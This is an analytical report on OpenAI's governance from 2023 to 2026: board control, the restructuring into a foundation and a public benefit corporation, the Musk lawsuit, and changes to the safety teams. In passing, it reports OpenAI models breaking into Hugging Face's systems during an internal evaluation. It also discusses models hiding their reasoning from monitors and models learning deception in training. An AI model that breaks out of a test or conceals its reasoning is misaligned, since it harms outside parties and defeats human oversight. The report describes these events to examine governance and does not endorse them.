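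The habit mattered so much to this board because of safety. McCauley testified that the structure could resist investors only if OpenAI's leaders kept the directors informed, and that the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who appeared for Musk, made a related argument about a release that Musk's lawyers said had skipped a safety review. He said a board could not accept a chief executive's false statement that no review was needed, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side had paid Schizer at least $300,000, and he was assuming the facts that its lawyers hoped to prove. His principle is still sound, because part-time directors cannot test a model themselves and depend on what the company tells them.

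The dispute was also about who would control the board. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised "frantic corner-cutting" around the release of ChatGPT and praised Anthropic's caution. Altman reportedly clashed with her over it. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), argued that the paper was a pretext for removing her. The board had been unable to agree on new directors, and without Toner it would have had five members, three of them executives. Those three could have filled the vacancies with Altman's allies and given him a lasting majority.

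This explains why the directors moved when they did, but it is inferred from the number of seats, not from any known statement by Altman. It also depends on Sutskever voting with Altman. Sutskever had spent a year thinking about how to remove him, so Altman's majority was less secure than it looked.

### Whether money overruled the board

On one reading of these events, the safeguard failed because people with financial power could override the board. The directors had complete legal control and no court intervened, but they lost to people who had no vote on the board. Microsoft could offer the staff new jobs, Thrive could decide whether to buy their shares, and the company could not train its next model without outside money. Sutskever told the court that "if there's no funding, there is no big computer". Toner and McCauley argued more broadly in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies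 must not govern themselves. Ebrahim, who wrote Digital Planet's account, likewise concluded that even a reformed board would not be enough without strong regulation.

The best reply is that the board lost through its own mistakes. It had a long document about Altman's conduct but showed the staff none of it. It appointed an interim chief executive who wanted Altman back, and it lost the support of Sutskever, whose vote had made the dismissal possible. Nadella called the operation "amateur city". If the board had explained itself, warned Microsoft and found a successor the staff respected, its decision might have lasted. The employees may also have acted out of loyalty or confusion as much as greed, since the only detailed case they heard that weekend came from Altman's side.

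The settlement was only a partial defeat for the board. Altman spent more than three months without a board seat, one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on, and OpenAI commissioned an outside investigation.

The reply explains why the board lost so quickly, but it does not show that a better-prepared board would have won. The directors kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to mobilise staff and investors against them, and he did. Consulting more widely would have started that fight earlier. A clear explanation might have kept some researchers, but the rest would still have had Microsoft's job offer and the prospect of the share sale. Money alone was probably not enough to reverse the decision, but the employees' threat to leave would have been much weaker without Microsoft's backing.

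### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

Fried and Reiter blame the safeguard of having directors like OpenAI's, whom they call "self-appointed mission guardians" because they choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Critics usually expect such guardians to do too little because they will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much, since nobody can replace them and they receive no reward tied to the mission's success.

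Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with the power to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disagreements in private for about twenty years. Then in July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several US states sold Unilever securities, lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls. The directors had cost investors money and produced the opposite of what they wanted, a result Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

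Fried and Reiter see the same result at OpenAI. They write that the directors nearly destroyed the company, and that Altman ended up back in charge while the directors most worried about him lost their seats. Sutskever and Murati later left to start competing companies. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors did not seem to have the same safety experience as the old ones. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if the directors had answered to investors.

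WilmerHale's finding that the board did not expect to destabilise OpenAI is perhaps the best support for this argument. Directors elected by investors usually know how those investors will react to a change of chief executive. OpenAI's directors were free to ignore the company's investors and seem to have badly misjudged how they would react.

The evidence that the directors harmed OpenAI is weaker than the evidence that they endangered it. The company's valuation rose from about $86 billion in the planned share sale to more than $500 billion by early 2026, and Fried and Reiter usually write that the directors harmed "or at least endangered" investors. The harm to the mission is uncertain too. Both Sutskever and Murati had lost confidence in Altman before the vote, so they might have left anyway. Sutskever said in his deposition that he left because he had "a big new vision", according to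 CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI before and after the dismissal. It would be fairer to compare what happened with what would have happened if the board had not acted, since it would then have gone on overseeing safety with information it did not trust.

The comparison with Ben & Jerry's is also loose. Unilever owned the company and could use its own legal powers to bypass the directors, while OpenAI's investors had no such powers and needed the staff's help. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they have only two cases and that the directors' real motives may have differed from their stated ones. Fried also discloses that he gave expert evidence in a confidential arbitration related to one of the conflicts he writes about.

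Their argument depends more on the power of money than they acknowledge. The dismissal ended up hurting the mission because Microsoft and the employees were able to reverse it. If they had been unable to, the directors could still have hurt investors, but they would have replaced Altman as they wanted. Making it easier for investors to remove such directors would reduce the risk of another crisis, but it would also let investors do alone what in 2023 they could do only with the staff's help.

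## How OpenAI's restructuring redivided control, 2024 to 2026

The nonprofit still legally controlled OpenAI after Altman returned in November 2023. In December 2024, OpenAI's leaders proposed ending that control. By then, investors had made some of their funding conditional on a restructuring.

### Money with a condition attached

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, on terms that would turn the investment into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional for-profit form. Lenders, unlike shareholders, can demand repayment. If OpenAI had failed to convert, it would have owed $6.6 billion while it was still losing money, and it would probably have had to raise that sum from other investors on worse terms.

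SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, set a similar condition in April 2025. Part of its $40 billion investment depended on this restructuring or one like it, according to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post adds that the capped-profit structure seemed to make investors nervous.

Neither condition gave an investor a vote, but OpenAI had agreed to terms that would cost it money if it refused to restructure.

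### The first plan and its critics

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science, and would own shares in the new company. Press reports in January 2025 valued those shares at about $30 billion, which was 19 per cent of OpenAI at its October valuation, or 9 per cent at the $340 billion valuation it was then seeking. At either valuation, the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with no special powers.

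Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from former OpenAI employees, nonprofit representatives and experts in law and AI, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. OpenAI's purpose under its founding documents is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and building AGI is only one way to pursue it. The signatories argued that the nonprofit therefore had no legal power to hand over control of AGI's development if doing so threatened that purpose.

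They also worried that the attorneys general would lose their power to enforce the directors' duty to the public, leaving only shareholders able to sue.

OpenAI's leaders wanted capital, and they expected the nonprofit to become one of the largest in the world. The signatories replied that no amount of money would serve the nonprofit's purpose better than control of a leading AI company. Their argument is strongest if dangerous AI is close, because the nonprofit could not stop a release by giving grants to hospitals. It is weaker if the nonprofit could no longer use its control, as the events of November 2023 suggested. In that case, the nonprofit would have given up power it mostly could not exercise in return for money it could spend.

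The signatories also asked why safeguards that Altman had described to Congress in May 2023 had become obstacles a year later, a question OpenAI found harder to answer. Altman had testified that OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its long-term mission, and he listed nonprofit control, the directors' duty to the mission, a majority-independent board, the profit cap and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI.

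OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May, answers a separate petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus and commitment to its founding principles. But ten days earlier, OpenAI had conceded the critics' main point by announcing that the nonprofit would stay in control, though it still intended to remove the profit cap.

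*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) credits the change to pressure from the two attorneys general. The claim is plausible, although Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, was describing her own success. She had been reviewing the plan since October 2024 with outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and OpenAI had good reason to avoid a court fight with the officials who supervise charities.

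Investors accepted the change. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 with the nonprofit still appointing the board. This suggests that investors had cared more about the limit on their profits than about who chose the directors, and that the December plan gave up more control than the funding required.

### Who appoints and removes the directors

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), and Delaware issued a statement of no objection on much the same conditions. The memorandum is a contract that neither side can end alone, and any dispute over it goes to a San Francisco court.

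Under the memorandum, the Foundation holds special voting shares, called Class N, that give it the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and a right to remove them. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell the company or its main assets, issue more Class N shares, or create most kinds of new share with a vote on directors. It needs the same approval for any change to its charter or bylaws that would particularly harm the Class N holder. Without these approval rights, OpenAI Group could have made the Foundation's shares worthless, for example by issuing a new class with more votes.

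The Foundation can still give up control voluntarily, but it must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control or a reduction in its Class N rights. The notice requirement does not let the attorney general veto either change, but it would allow time to ask a court to intervene.

Unlike Larkfield's, OpenAI's other shareholders also have some power over the board. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though those other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. In October 2025 the Foundation held about 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, the others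 need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares, which they cannot reach without Microsoft.

Even if shareholders removed directors, the Foundation would choose the replacements, so shareholders cannot take over the board. The threat of removal may still make directors more careful about offending investors, and it will grow if new share issues reduce the Foundation's percentage stake.

### What the Foundation gained and lost financially

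The Foundation's 26 per cent stake was worth about $130 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit had owned roughly 2 per cent of the business and was entitled to all profits above the investors' caps.

Suppose, for example, that investors and employees would all have reached their caps once OpenAI had paid out $1 trillion in profits. If OpenAI paid out only $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received $10 billion under the old terms and would receive $130 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $3 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $2 trillion under the old terms, compared with $780 billion under the new ones, before counting the warrant. The new terms therefore give the nonprofit more money in the more likely outcomes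 and less in the extreme ones, which OpenAI had designed the cap for.

Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias safety decisions, because the Foundation gets the extra shares only if OpenAI grows very fast. Tenfold growth from the October 2025 valuation would make the company worth about $5 trillion. The Foundation's directors would not receive the shares personally, so the temptation is weaker than a bonus would be. But the Foundation, which is responsible for telling the company when to wait, still has a financial interest in fast growth.

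### The rule for safety decisions

OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", instead of balancing interests as they usually would. If delaying a model for three months for safety reasons would cost $2 billion in sales, the board could not count the loss to shareholders as a reason to release it, although an ordinary board could.

Directors can still take money into account indirectly. A director might sincerely believe that humanity is safer if OpenAI stays ahead of careless competitors, and that staying ahead takes revenue. The charter does not rule out that argument, because the argument is about the mission. The rule therefore does more to protect a cautious board from investors than to restrain a board that believes OpenAI must stay ahead.

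OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as a safety and security issue. The memorandum counts all decisions of the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, as safety and security issues. But the rule might not cover a decision to lobby against an AI law, for example.

The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release even when the model passes the tests in OpenAI's safety framework.

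The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. He can attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as its directors. This access partly addresses the old board's complaint that it could not find out what the company was doing, but it would not help if the chief executive also misled OpenAI Group's directors.

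Outsiders cannot tell exactly how much power the committee has, because OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines its authority. The memorandum clearly covers releases, but it is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test. This matters because a model can do harm before its release, as when OpenAI models in an internal evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports Kolter's testimony that the committee had used its authority over releases to formally request two delays.

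### If the Foundation disagreed with management

Suppose OpenAI's managers want to release a model that the Foundation's directors think is too dangerous. The committee can order a halt, and OpenAI Group has agreed by contract to respect its decision. If managers went ahead anyway, the Foundation could sue to enforce the contract. It could also replace OpenAI Group's directors with others who would replace the chief executive. Shareholders would have a weak legal case against the delay, because the directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests in a safety decision.

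The Foundation would have fewer options in a dispute about business strategy. If managers wanted to spend heavily on a product that the Foundation considered a distraction from the mission, the committee could not stop them unless the product raised a safety issue. OpenAI Group's directors could weigh profit against the mission, as directors of other public benefit corporations do. The Foundation could object, but its only strong remedy would be to replace the directors, unless the plan required the Foundation's written approval.

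The Foundation would be in a similar position if it wanted more computing power for safety research. OpenAI Group must give the Foundation reasonable access to its staff, models and research free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if they disagree about what it needs. The Foundation could use this right to build its own team of model testers. But the clause covers support for the Foundation's own work, and gives it no general right to divide OpenAI Group's chips between the next product and safety research.

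As of September 2026, there was no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, according to Not For Private Gain. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to describe oversight. Still, a committee of part-time directors with no staff depends on the company's employees to explain the risks of its models.

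The larger difficulty is that in September 2026 Altman and every other Foundation director except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. In any of these disputes, nearly all the directors deciding whether to overrule the company would already have heard its case as company directors, and might have approved the disputed decision.

The overlap gives the Foundation one advantage. If most of these directors lost confidence in the chief executive, they could dismiss him at once, acting as OpenAI Group's board, without appointing anyone first. But the Foundation's separate powers are useful mainly when the two boards disagree, which can hardly happen while they have almost the same members.

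To reduce this problem, the attorneys general required directors who sit on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties. They also required the Foundation to have a second director who serves only on its own board by late October 2026. It had not named one by early September. Two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards, and both run companies that are large customers of OpenAI. Those companies benefit from getting new products early, though they may want safe products as much as anyone.

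### Whether the nonprofit kept control

The nonprofit appoints the board and can halt releases, whereas the December 2024 plan would have made it an ordinary minority shareholder. Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on that plan.

The nonprofit has less control than it had under the 2019 structure, when it had authority over every business decision and could put the mission first in all of them. It now has a veto on safety matters, the right to approve listed decisions and the power to appoint directors. It also lost the right to govern AGI. Microsoft's earlier licence excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept such a system off the market, but the new terms no longer exclude it.

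The OpenAI Charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. This promise survived the restructuring in a weaker form. The attorneys general made OpenAI Group adopt the Charter's principles, but the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be more binding.

Critics, including Ebrahim, have also noted that OpenAI's tax filings used to describe its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", but the filing for 2024 left out "safely". The change is weak evidence that the nonprofit lost control, and better evidence of how OpenAI prefers to describe itself than of what its directors must do. The legal purpose that Not For Private Gain quoted in April 2025, before the restructuring, did not contain the word either, and the settlement added a safety rule that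 is now in OpenAI's charter for the business.

On paper, the Foundation has narrower powers than before but enough to stop a dangerous release. It is unclear whether its directors would use them against a company they also run. Staff of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote the 2026 assessment, and they have campaigned against the restructuring. But their concern about the overlapping boards rests on public facts, and the attorneys general thought it serious enough to require a remedy.

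The attorneys general can press the Foundation to act. Its board members must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company executives must be available every quarter. OpenAI Group must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to contain experimental models, which OpenAI disputes.

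### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, tried to have a court dismantle its for-profit company and remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs. He sued in 2024, accusing the two men of unjustly enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use donated assets for their public purpose. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), a win could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit.

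The three-week trial covered the founders' early arguments about money and control. By 2017 they had agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, but disagreed about who should run it. In early 2018 Musk proposed either taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into his car company, Tesla (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused, and Musk left the board that year.

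Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had turned the nonprofit into a "shell" by moving its employees and intellectual property into the for-profit company. They said that after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, OpenAI abandoned openness and safety to enrich investors and insiders. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk complained that Altman and Brockman had shifted to making money behind his back. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had supported a for-profit arm and had attached no conditions to his donations, so there was no trust for him to enforce. They also said he was trying to damage a competitor of his company, xAI.

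The 2018 proposals would have replaced nonprofit control with Musk's own, so it is hard to see him as its defender. But they do not refute his lawyers' claim about the shell, because a nonprofit can lose its independence whatever the motives of the person who complains.

The jury never reached that question. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, its nine members unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Each claim had a cut-off date between August 2021 and August 2022, and he could sue only over harms that arose after it. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that the jury also left open whether Microsoft had assisted a breach, and whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a competing business should have barred him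 from relief.

Musk promised to appeal, but he normally cannot appeal while other parts of the case remain open. The next day, his side asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. By August 2026 she had not granted one and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case. An appeal by xAI that summer concerned a different lawsuit, about trade secrets.

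In his remaining claims, Musk accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition, for instance by limiting investors' freedom to back other AI companies. The judge has said she doubts these claims because competition in AI is fierce, and in July she appointed a mediator. A ruling on them would not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. For now, the public has to rely mainly on the attorneys general to enforce that mission.

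### The postponed share sale

OpenAI was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public. On 8 June 2026, it announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of its filing to the US securities regulator. It said it had not chosen a date for the sale and that some of its plans would be easier as a private company. In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be public in 2027, or sooner if business accelerated.

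On 11 September Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. He told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", listing then would be ill-advised (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also defended OpenAI's complicated structure, saying the company needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interests.

There were also financial reasons to wait. In June, before OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, the New York Times reported that the company was leaning towards listing in 2027. A main consideration then was the listing of SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then fallen sharply. OpenAI also didn't need the money immediately. Friar called a listing "another fundraise" and said the $122 billion from the March fundraise gave the company flexibility, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman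 calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). Safety may well have strengthened the case for delay, but the decision is poor evidence that OpenAI would accept a large financial loss for safety.

Altman's broader point about shareholders is sound. Once OpenAI is listed, many more shareholders will hold enough stock to sue its directors, and employees will see the same day if a cautious decision lowers the share price. The mission-only rule would protect directors in court on safety matters, but not from a falling share price.

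Altman said in late 2026 that OpenAI still plans to go public eventually, TheWrap reported. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because OpenAI Group cannot weaken the Class N shares without the Foundation's approval. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that those powers and the committee's contract will survive. If new investors ask for weaker Class N rights, the Foundation's directors will decide whether to agree. In September 2026, all but one of those directors also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, which would be selling the shares.

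## OpenAI's safety teams: computing power, reporting lines and dismissals

The employees who inform the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee depend on OpenAI's managers, who decide how many chips a safety team gets, whom it reports to and whether its members keep their jobs.

### The promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who worked on alignment, or making AI systems act as their developers intend. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then.

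Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*. Leike explained his resignation on X, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported a few days later that the team had never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Fortune's sources were anonymous people familiar with the team and probably sympathetic to it, but Leike had made a similar complaint under his own name, and OpenAI has published no figures that contradict them.

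Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In a longer post, he and Brockman defended OpenAI's record on safe deployment and said they would accept release delays if safety required them. They did not address the 20 per cent. In August 2024 Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company, and he presented this as the promise made in July 2023. The new wording made the promise easier to keep, because OpenAI could count work on making the current ChatGPT refuse dangerous requests, which has little to do with controlling a superintelligent system.

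OpenAI had never said how it would spread the computing over the four years. If it had secured 100 units by July 2023, the team was due 20. OpenAI could have supplied five units a year, or one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. The second schedule would have given the team less than one unit by the time Leike resigned, and OpenAI could still have claimed to be keeping its promise.

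The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company was growing quickly. If it used 1,000 units in the fourth year, even 17 units would be less than 2 per cent of that year's total. Outsiders could not check the starting figure either, because "secured" might include chips that a supplier had agreed to deliver years later.

OpenAI's leaders decided both what the promise meant and how many chips went to products, and the team had no contract to enforce. The nonprofit board could have insisted on a schedule, but Sutskever, the team's most senior advocate, had lost his board seat after the attempt to remove Altman. OpenAI could fairly have argued that a small new team could not make good use of a fifth of its chips at once. That would justify a slow start, but not refusing computing power for research the team was ready to do.

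### Moving safety into the research organisation

OpenAI had another team for catastrophic risks, called Preparedness, which tested whether models could help with threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its leadership changed often. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other research in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the job in 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson then told the newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI had spread preparedness work across several teams (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). The company had also placed safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, a group of staff who review risk assessments and advise management before a release.

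In July 2026 OpenAI combined its safety and research organisations. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, a research vice president and head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement, reporting to Glaese, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

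Chen argued that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches. If testers first see a model two weeks before its release and find that it learned to deceive people during training, OpenAI can either add a safeguard quickly or delay the launch to retrain the model. If the testers had worked with the researchers from the beginning, they might have changed the training method early enough to avoid that choice.

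The case against the change is that it makes safety staff less independent of the people whose work they check. Suppose a researcher wants to start a large training run and a safety tester wants to wait. If they belong to separate departments, their managers may have to take the dispute to a senior executive. If both report to Glaese, she can settle it without telling anyone above her. The tester may also hesitate to criticise a project that their boss needs to succeed. Glaese's background in alignment makes her a better choice than a product manager, but it does not remove the conflict in her job.

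OpenAI's chief scientist led the Superalignment team, yet it still could not get the chips it wanted, which is a reason to doubt that closeness to research is enough. A separate safety department would have had to ask the same leaders for chips, probably with fewer allies among the researchers, so independence would not have solved the problem. The team lacked the right to a definite amount of computing power, and neither Chen's memo nor OpenAI's public statements about the reorganisation gave safety staff that right.

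The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, first repeated the report without asking OpenAI for comment, then added the company's denial. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

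According to both accounts, OpenAI had divided the work by subject among senior staff. The accounts differ over whether the people doing it still formed a team, which outsiders cannot settle. Constantin made the more useful criticism that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. A model might be only moderately good at finding security flaws and at working unsupervised, yet dangerous because it could do both. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could still combine such findings, but Jain would be doing so for the research organisation, and the advisory group cannot stop a release.

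### Warnings that reached executives and the board

The New York Times found evidence that OpenAI's executives put release dates ahead of a specific safety concern. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) described emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the Hugging Face attack. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that OpenAI added no security measures.

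The reporters saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns, so the warning is well documented. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. Nobody has shown that closer monitoring would have prevented the attack. Still, by the employees' account, the executives decided against more caution because it would take too much time.

Older warnings concerned the possible theft of OpenAI's technology. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Their accounts appeared in a November 2026 investigation, which NDTV republished as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared store, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. It also did not regularly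 review the security of internal tools such as its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools and did not always check whether the changes had created a vulnerability.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, wrote a memo in 2023 titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members later that year, after an outsider had broken into OpenAI's systems and taken details about GPT-4. OpenAI told Reuters that the intruder had reached only internal Slack messaging channels that were open to the whole company.

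Some of the employees who raised concerns concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI replied that it is one of the most heavily targeted organisations in the world and invests in security accordingly. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and now reviews its internal tools regularly. The word "now" is consistent with the employees' claim that it previously did not. NDTV also reported that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure. This suggests that OpenAI could find staff for security work once an attack had made the risk hard to ignore.

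Reuters' sources described managers afraid of falling behind competitors, not an investor ordering OpenAI to neglect security. Investors' expectations may have contributed to that fear, but a company can choose to neglect security without any instruction from its funders.

### What employees persuaded OpenAI's leaders to do

Employees had more success with a complaint about politics. Brockman and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future and planned to give another $25 million. Leading the Future is a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums in American elections). It opposed AI regulation, and some of OpenAI's researchers disliked its aims and tactics.

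In May 2026 employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to explain the company's connection to the political committee Leading the Future. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* described the meeting as tense. On 1 June OpenAI published a post saying that no outside political group spoke for it and that it did not direct the committee. The post reassured some staff, but Lehane had advised on the committee's creation, and the head of an affiliated group told Transformer by text that OpenAI was one of his four funders. Leading the Future denied that OpenAI had ever funded it or its affiliates.

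*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told staff at the start of October that he had no plans to make the second donation because the committee had become "so much of a distraction". The next day Semafor published internal Slack messages about the dispute in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). The Arabic-language newspaper Emarat Al Youm summarised that report in *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ لضغوط* (2026), which said that employees had warned managers about damage to OpenAI's reputation and the loss of talented staff to Anthropic.

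Brockman's explanation is consistent with the headline's claim that employees forced him to back down, although he may have had other reasons. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) pointed out that he had already given the first $25 million. The money was also Brockman's, and no OpenAI product depended on it, so the reversal did not hurt the company. Staff warned that they might leave for a competitor, the same threat that had brought Altman back in 2023, but they won a much smaller concession.

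Employees also tried to slow AI development as a whole. In the summer of 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to pace the development of advanced AI. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who coined the term "pacing", counted 1,386 signatories across the industry and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of the leading labs' staff, according to Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

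Altman endorsed the idea of pacing in September. By then the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public, a researcher at Anthropic had resigned with a warning about human extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace, so the petition was at most one of several reasons for Altman's endorsement. The signatories wanted the government to restrain every company, and they did not threaten to resign if OpenAI carried on. This made the petition easy for Altman to support, because OpenAI would not have to give up anything its competitors could keep.

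### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, while it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

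Korbak and Balesni had campaigned for OpenAI to preserve "monitorability". Many recent models write out intermediate steps before answering, and investigators can read these steps for signs that a model is planning something it should not. Some newer designs would let a model do more of this reasoning internally, which might make it more capable but would leave people with less to read. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody could see.

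On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article republished as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, that OpenAI's security staff called the three researchers to meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The investigators suspected that information had reached Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had worked on METR's investigation. They found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with him on the app Signal. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

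Greenblatt denied leaking anything to The Information, and the three denied sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak said he had deliberately used a common security practice and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and had first removed company secrets from it. OpenAI responded that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

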